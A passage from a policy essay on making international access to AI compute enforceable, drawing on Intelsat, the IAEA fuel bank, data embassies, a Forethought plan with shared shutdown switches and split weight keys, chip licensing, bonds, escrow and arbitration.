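Gulf states are also looking for ways around the Strait of Hormuz. The United Arab Emirates plans to expand its ports on the Gulf of Oman and reduce its dependence on the strait to "zero", according to The National's *Charging fees for passage through Strait of Hormuz 'could drive global inflation'* (2026). Europe built Galileo for similar reasons, even though it could already use GPS for free.

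Just Security's *Legal and Operational Issues in the Strait of Hormuz* concludes that the law protects transit passage strongly but offers no reliable way to enforce it against a state that violates it on a large scale. Compute would be even harder to protect, because a navy can escort a tanker past a hostile coast but cannot make a provider's staff run a training job. A guarantee for compute would therefore have to bind the operator before a dispute began, through technical controls or penalties large enough to deter refusal.

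## What would make an international access guarantee enforceable?

An access guarantee would be hard to break if the provider, its home state and the host state had all accepted it, a tribunal could rule on a cut-off within days, and a developer that won its case had computing capacity available. No existing institution offers all of this. Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, came closest to binding everyone who could refuse service, and the most detailed proposal for AI borrows heavily from it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a reserve of nuclear fuel for countries whose suppliers fail to deliver.

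### Intelsat's votes and prices

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat to own and run a worldwide communications satellite system. The United States could have built one alone. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) explains that the United States worked with other countries because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and would have needed foreign governments to agree to ground stations anyway.

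Votes depended on how much each member was expected to use the system. The United States began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members, which meant at least some European support. For several of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so with their support the United States could eventually go ahead without Europe.

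The permanent rules, which took effect in 1973, weakened the American position. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) capped any governor at 40% of the board's votes. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors. A member with 40% could block the first route alone but needed three allies to block the second.

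Customers benefited more from Intelsat's duty to serve all areas of the world without discrimination and to charge every applicant the same rate for the same type of use. Intelsat also owned the satellites, so a member could not cut off a customer simply by giving orders to a company that owned them. This protection was incomplete at first, because Comsat, an American company, managed the system during a transition that lasted until 1979.

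The pricing rule later helped end the arrangement. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables forced Intelsat to lower its prices in rich countries, and the rule required it to lower them in poor countries too, where it could have charged much more. Rich members lost interest, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. A shared compute provider that charged everyone the same price could face a similar problem if its largest customers found cheaper machines elsewhere.

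### The duties that survived two sales

Intelsat's members kept a small organisation, ITSO, to supervise the private company. ITSO has 149 member states, including the United States, China, Iran and North Korea. In the Public Services Agreement, its contract with ITSO, the company promised to maintain global coverage, serve "lifeline" customers who qualified for special contracts, and give everyone non-discriminatory access.

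These duties outlasted a change of owner. In July 2025 SES, a Luxembourg satellite company, received the last approvals it needed to buy Intelsat for $3.1 billion (SES, 2025). The FCC (2025) found that the sale would not affect Intelsat's obligations, partly because conditions on some of its American satellite licences require any successor to sign the Public Services Agreement.

ITSO's members also have leverage over the company through their collective rights to certain orbital positions and radio frequencies, which their treaty calls the "Common Heritage". According to ITSO, since 2017, if the company gives up these frequencies, misuses them or goes bankrupt, the countries that register them may authorise only operators that have accepted the duty to serve by signing a public services agreement.

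Host states could make fair access a condition of something data centres need, such as a grid connection. The duty could then pass to each new owner of the site. This would bind the provider and probably make it less willing to cut off a customer, but its home state could still order it to do so.

The ITSO treaty also covers home states. Its amended text, published in *Amendments to the Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization “INTELSAT”* (Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, 2009), requires each member to take the actions the company needs to fulfil its duties. If Arden, the home state in the earlier example, had signed such a clause for compute, its order to drop Belmar's developer would have broken the treaty.

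Enforcing these duties in a hurry would be difficult:

- The treaty directs ITSO to supervise fair access "when space segment capacity is available on a commercial basis". A similar clause for compute would excuse a provider whose machines were full.
- The director general can take the company to arbitration, on conditions that the member states set. The treaty gives ordinary customers no such right.
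- In a dispute between members, the respondent has 60 days to name an arbitrator. The two sides' arbitrators then have 30 days to agree on a president, and if they fail, an official has ten more to choose one. A tribunal might therefore not exist for 100 days, while the developer in the earlier example needed 84 to find other machines.
- ITSO gets its money from the company it supervises. During the sale it asked for a better arrangement, and the FCC replied that the transaction did not change the existing one.

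The last lifeline contracts expired in 2019, so ITSO now mostly protects global coverage and equal access. Its history shows that a duty to serve can survive privatisation and a takeover. It is much weaker evidence on whether the duty would hold against a government determined to deny service, because satellite customers today have many other suppliers, so a refusal would harm them less.

### A reserve of uranium

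The IAEA protects the supply of nuclear fuel by keeping its own reserve of low-enriched uranium. Its fuel bank at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Kazakhstan holds 90 tonnes, enough to make reactor fuel that would power a large city for three years.

A country can ask for low-enriched uranium from the IAEA's bank if exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to one of its nuclear power plants and it cannot get any from the market or another state, according to the IAEA's *Use of LEU stored at the bank*. It must also have an agreement that opens all its peaceful nuclear activities to IAEA inspection, and the inspectors must have found no diversion of nuclear material. The IAEA's director general decides whether the country meets the criteria and keeps the agency's board informed.

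The country pays the market price, and the IAEA uses the money to refill the bank. Nuclear Engineering International reported that donors pledged about $125 million plus €25 million. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, pledged $50 million and the US government $49.5 million.

The IAEA owns and controls the uranium, while Kazakhstan operates the site. A reserve is useful only if the surrounding countries allow its contents to leave. World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements* reports that the agency also needed an agreement with Russia to move the uranium across Russian territory. The agency later made one with China.

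An early plan for the IAEA's uranium reserve limited its use to disruptions that were not technical or commercial. Carnegie Endowment (2009) doubted that the director general could tell the difference, because the IAEA does not see the terms of fuel contracts. The current criteria rely more on whether the country can find another supply. A compute reserve should do the same, since a provider can easily pass off a political refusal as a fault or a shortage. If a developer has lost access to compute and cannot find a replacement, the reserve could supply some before a tribunal decides who was to blame.

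### Why compute is hard to stockpile

Uranium stored for years can still produce the same amount of electricity. Reactors refuel only every year or two, so a country usually has time to wait for a delivery. The IAEA fuel bank's first shipment, which held enough for one reload of a typical reactor, took four weeks to arrive (World Nuclear News, *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*).

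Unused computing time cannot be saved for later. A government could store chips, but they would go out of date, and in an emergency they would be useless without a building, power and cooling. A compute reserve therefore has to be a working data centre with spare machines.

If a group of countries kept 40,000 chips idle that would otherwise rent for an illustrative $2 an hour each, it would give up about $700 million a year, more than four times what donors pledged to set up the fuel bank. It would be cheaper to rent the chips to customers who agree to give them up at a few days' notice. If those customers paid 60% of the normal price, the reserve would cost about $280 million a year. This arrangement would only suit work that can wait, such as research experiments.

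### Data embassies

A data embassy is a site in one country where another country keeps government data under special legal protection. Estonia signed the first data embassy agreement with Luxembourg in 2017, to keep copies of its most important databases beyond the reach of an invader. Luxembourg agreed to treat the premises much like an embassy, so its officials may not enter without Estonia's permission, and nobody may search or seize the equipment.

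This works for Estonia because it controls its own systems in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's promise covers the main remaining risk. A developer that rents from a foreign cloud provider would get less protection. If Belmar's developer rented machines in Luxembourg from Arden's provider, Luxembourg could promise never to touch them. But neither Arden nor the provider would have promised anything, so the provider could still close the developer's account from an office in Arden.

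Immunity could even make a guarantee harder to enforce. If it covered the provider's premises, a Luxembourg court might be unable to send anyone in to enforce an order to restore service.

A data embassy would protect a developer better if the developer or its government owned the machines and employed the people who ran them. The host state would also have to promise to keep supplying electricity and network connections, because a ban on entering the building does not stop anyone from cutting a cable outside it.

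### Negotiated guarantees

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without frontier AI negotiate for access before a crisis, alone or in groups. They want standing assurances like those that governments already use for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, remedies, and exemptions for allies. They also suggest "fallback purchase rights", which would let a country buy a substitute if its access ended. Their proposals are about finished models, but all of them could apply to compute.

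Some countries have something to offer in return for guaranteed access. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and China dominates the supply of several raw materials. The United Arab Emirates obtained a framework for a huge AI campus partly by accepting American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. A guarantee of that kind reduces the risk of an unexpected cutoff, but the country keeps its compute only while it meets demands about its foreign policy, which is close to the coercion the guarantee was supposed to prevent.

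Someone must also apply the published criteria. If the home state both writes them and decides whether a developer has met them, it can always find a reason to refuse. Woodward and Rogoyski do not specify who should decide or what the remedy should be. Both questions matter more for compute than for finished models, which are easier to replace.

A right to buy new chips would do little for a developer that needs compute quickly, and the government behind the cut-off could probably block the sale. A right to buy the machines already in the host country would be more useful. Before any cut-off, the developer's government would need to train local staff and obtain a copy of the software that runs the machines. The host state would also have to enforce the purchase against a provider whose home state had forbidden the sale.

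The US government already follows similar advice. Woodward and Rogoyski point to a June 2026 presidential memorandum that tells national security agencies to use AI models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems.

### The Forethought draft

A more ambitious approach is for several governments to own the compute together. The research organisation Forethought sets out such a plan in unusual detail in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which it describes as work in progress. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

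The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would follow shares, so the United States alone could carry any vote that needs a simple majority. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

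The two-thirds rule may not stop the United States from deciding alone. Companies could own shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. The only remaining check would be the other founders' separate consent, which the plan's summary requires but the draft treaty text in its appendix leaves out.

Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that could shut them down. The project would also encrypt its models' weights and divide them among the founding countries, six of which would have to agree before anyone could use the weights. Both measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once they had produced AGI. The treaty text has no clause on the switches.

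The project would itself deny compute to outsiders. Members could not train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval, and the right to buy frontier chips would be a benefit of membership. A country that trained such models without permission would lose its trade in AI products and its access to the project's finished models. This is closer to rule enforcement than to coercive denial, because the rule concerns training itself and countries would know it in advance. But the plan mainly protects the founding governments from one another, and an independent developer would have no guarantee.

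### Nine shutdown switches

The switches would help if the United States seized the data centres, because any other founder could use them to make the data centres useless. The switches would also let New Zealand stop a training run in Texas, or threaten to stop it unless the other members gave it something.

Suppose each of the nine holders independently has a 2% chance of misusing its switch in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. Over five years, it rises to about 60%.

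The project could reduce this risk by requiring several holders to act together, a form of threshold control. The table uses the same 2% figure.

| Holders needed for a shutdown | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Refusals that would block a justified one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 1 in 6 | 9 |
| 2 of 9 | 1 in 76 | 8 |
| 3 of 9 | 1 in 1,600 | 7 |
| 6 of 9 | 1 in 200 million | 4 |

A six-of-nine rule almost eliminates misuse, but five founders with a good reason for a shutdown could not carry it out. If the United States had seized the data centres, it would presumably refuse to press its own switch, and the shutdown would then fail if just three of the other eight hesitated. On these numbers, requiring two or three holders to act together looks like a better compromise.

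The figures in the table assume that each holder's mistakes are independent of the others', which is doubtful. Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States share intelligence, so the same false report could convince all five. A hacker who found a flaw in one switch could probably use it on the others. The United States also has considerable influence over the other eight holders, all of which are its allies. If there were a 1% chance each year of an event that led six holders to act wrongly together, the annual risk under the six-of-nine rule would be at least 1%, about two million times the figure in the table.

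Adding more holders would not help much if they all reacted the same way. Holders with different interests, sources of information and equipment would help more, but they would find it harder to agree on a justified shutdown.

### Dividing a key

Engineers could divide the weights by encrypting them and splitting the key. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is hidden in a curve, and each holder gets one point on it. Six points determine a curve that is a polynomial of degree five, just as two points determine a straight line. Any six of the nine holders can therefore reconstruct the curve and recover the key, while five learn nothing about the key.

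This protects a stored model from theft by one government, but it also lets any four holders stop everyone from using the model by refusing to hand over their points. If each holder had an independent 2% chance of refusing wrongly, the chance that four or more would do so is about 1 in 54,000. A shared crisis would make that chance much higher.

The protection is weaker once the project runs the model. The chips then need the weights in a usable form, and someone who physically controls the machines may be able to copy the weights. Forethought therefore proposes the split only "if technically feasible".

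### Who holds the building

Threshold control could also protect a developer that rents from an ordinary provider. The provider could set up its control plane so that closing a large customer's account required approval from two outside key holders, perhaps an arbitrator and a bank. An employee at headquarters then couldn't end a training run alone, even if a government ordered it.

Whoever controls a site can cut its power, regardless of any software protections. Cryptography can stop someone from using a machine or sending a valid shutdown command, but it can't keep a chip running without electricity. In the Forethought plan, the United States could turn off half the project's compute this way, and the other founders could do the same to the data centres on their own soil.

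Threshold control would still be worth having, because the provider or its home state would have to send someone to the building instead of cutting off access remotely, which would take longer and leave witnesses. If the building were in another country, the host state could refuse to let them in. Belmar would also find it much easier to prove that Arden had caused the loss.

Nobody has built even a prototype of a system for shared cryptographic control over training runs, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the idea as speculative. Designers have yet to settle who would hold the keys or what would happen if one holder did not respond. Under an access guarantee, the machines should normally keep running in that case. Under a scheme to prevent dangerous training, they would have to stop, so the same system could not easily serve both purposes.

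### Chips that need permission

Another group of proposals would put the controls inside the chip. Ansari describes a design by the researcher Petrie that spreads thousands of small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit has an allowance that falls as the chip works, and the chip fails if nobody renews the allowance with a signed digital licence. Each circuit would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. In another design, a chip would slow to 1% of its normal speed once its licence expired.

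These controls would create a new way to deny compute. A developer that owned such chips would depend on the licence issuer for as long as it used the chips, much as a developer that rents compute depends on its cloud provider. "Region locking" would go further by disabling a chip that could not prove its location. Ansari warns that the power to disable chips remotely would be a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states would find unacceptable.

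The same technology could protect access if its designers chose different rules. A chip that stores its allowance can keep working without contacting anyone until the allowance runs out. A licence for 12 weeks of full use that nobody could cancel early would in effect give the developer 12 weeks' notice of any cut-off. But it would also let a developer that had started something dangerous continue for up to 12 weeks, so governments worried about weapons would want much shorter licences.

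Chips with confidential computing could also help a developer answer accusations, for example by proving that a job had not used a banned dataset. A provider would then have less reason to stop the job on suspicion.

None of this is ready for an international guarantee. Ansari reports an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in metering of this kind, and another four years for it to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably break into individual chips, though doing this to thousands would be impractical. Ansari therefore proposes a more modest standard, in which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later.

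Location checks are closer to practical use. They measure how long a chip takes to respond to signals from servers at known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick response proves that the chip is nearby. One estimate puts the cost of setting up and maintaining a network of these servers at less than $1 million over several years. The checks would help a government enforce a ban on sending chips to a particular country, but they would not by themselves keep a developer's machines running.

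### Bonds, escrow and the other tools

Companies already use most of the remaining tools for other purposes. Escrow means leaving something valuable with a neutral third party, which hands it over when certain conditions are met.

| Tool | Whom it would deter | How soon it could restore compute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | The provider | Not directly, though the money could pay for other machines | The provider would still obey its government |
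| Escrow of saved models and software | Anyone who hopes to gain by destroying the developer's work | Hours after the developer finds machines | It supplies no chips |
| Fast arbitration | The provider | Days to weeks, if the provider has kept the machines free | It cannot cancel a government's order |
| Reserved capacity | Anyone, because a cut-off does less damage | Days | Expensive, and too small if many developers need it |
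| Mutual dependence | The home state | Only when the dispute ends | Retaliation can hurt both sides |

A bond is money that the provider loses if a tribunal finds that it wrongly cut a developer off. The bond deters the provider only if its size, multiplied by the chance of losing the case, exceeds what the provider expects to gain. If dropping a rival were worth $200 million to the provider, and it expected a 50% chance of losing, the bond would have to exceed $400 million. A bank could guarantee the payment, so the provider would not have to set aside that much cash. At an illustrative fee of 1%, the guarantee would cost $4 million a year, which is small compared with the rent on a large cluster.

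A bond is much less effective against a government order. A provider whose employees might go to prison will obey the order and lose the money. The contract could make the bond payable whatever the reason for the cut-off, but the bond would then work mostly as insurance, and the provider would charge the developer for the risk.

Keeping a copy of a model's training state in escrow takes comparatively few resources. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and resuming its training requires 16 bytes of data per parameter, or 16 terabytes in total. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, the developer could copy this to a neutral site in about 21 minutes. If the developer did this daily, a sudden cut-off would set training back by at most a day, plus the wait for new machines. Each extra copy could be stolen, so the developer should encrypt it and either store the key elsewhere or divide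 the key among several holders.

Commercial arbitration is faster than the ITSO procedure. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules, an emergency arbitrator normally rules within 15 days of receiving the file. A panel appointed in advance could be even quicker and apply the test for legitimate refusal described earlier. More than 170 countries have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards, although their courts don't all treat emergency orders the same way. Courts may also refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with their country's public policy, so a court in the provider's home state would be very unlikely to order the provider to break that state's sanctions.

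Reserved capacity is the only one of these tools that gives the developer machines while the dispute continues. In the earlier example, losing 40% of its compute cost the developer $80 million a week, or $960 million over 12 weeks. If a reserve replaced half of the missing machines after one week, the loss would fall to $520 million, and the threatener would have less leverage.

Mutual dependence puts pressure on the provider's home state, which the provider's bond and contract do not bind. Forethought mentions the threat of withholding chips or chipmaking machines from the United States. But a Dutch ban on selling lithography machines would take a long time to reduce the supply of compute, and Dutch developers would suffer from the shortage too. A state that hosts the provider's data centres could act faster by cutting their power, but that would probably hurt the developer it wanted to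 help.

Smaller measures are more credible. The host could stop approving the provider's new data centres, or suspend its government contracts, until the developer's service returned. The provider would lose business while its existing customers kept access to its machines, giving it a strong reason to lobby its own government. An access treaty could list such measures in advance and let the host state use them as soon as the panel had ruled, so that the home state would know the consequences before ordering the provider to cut off service.
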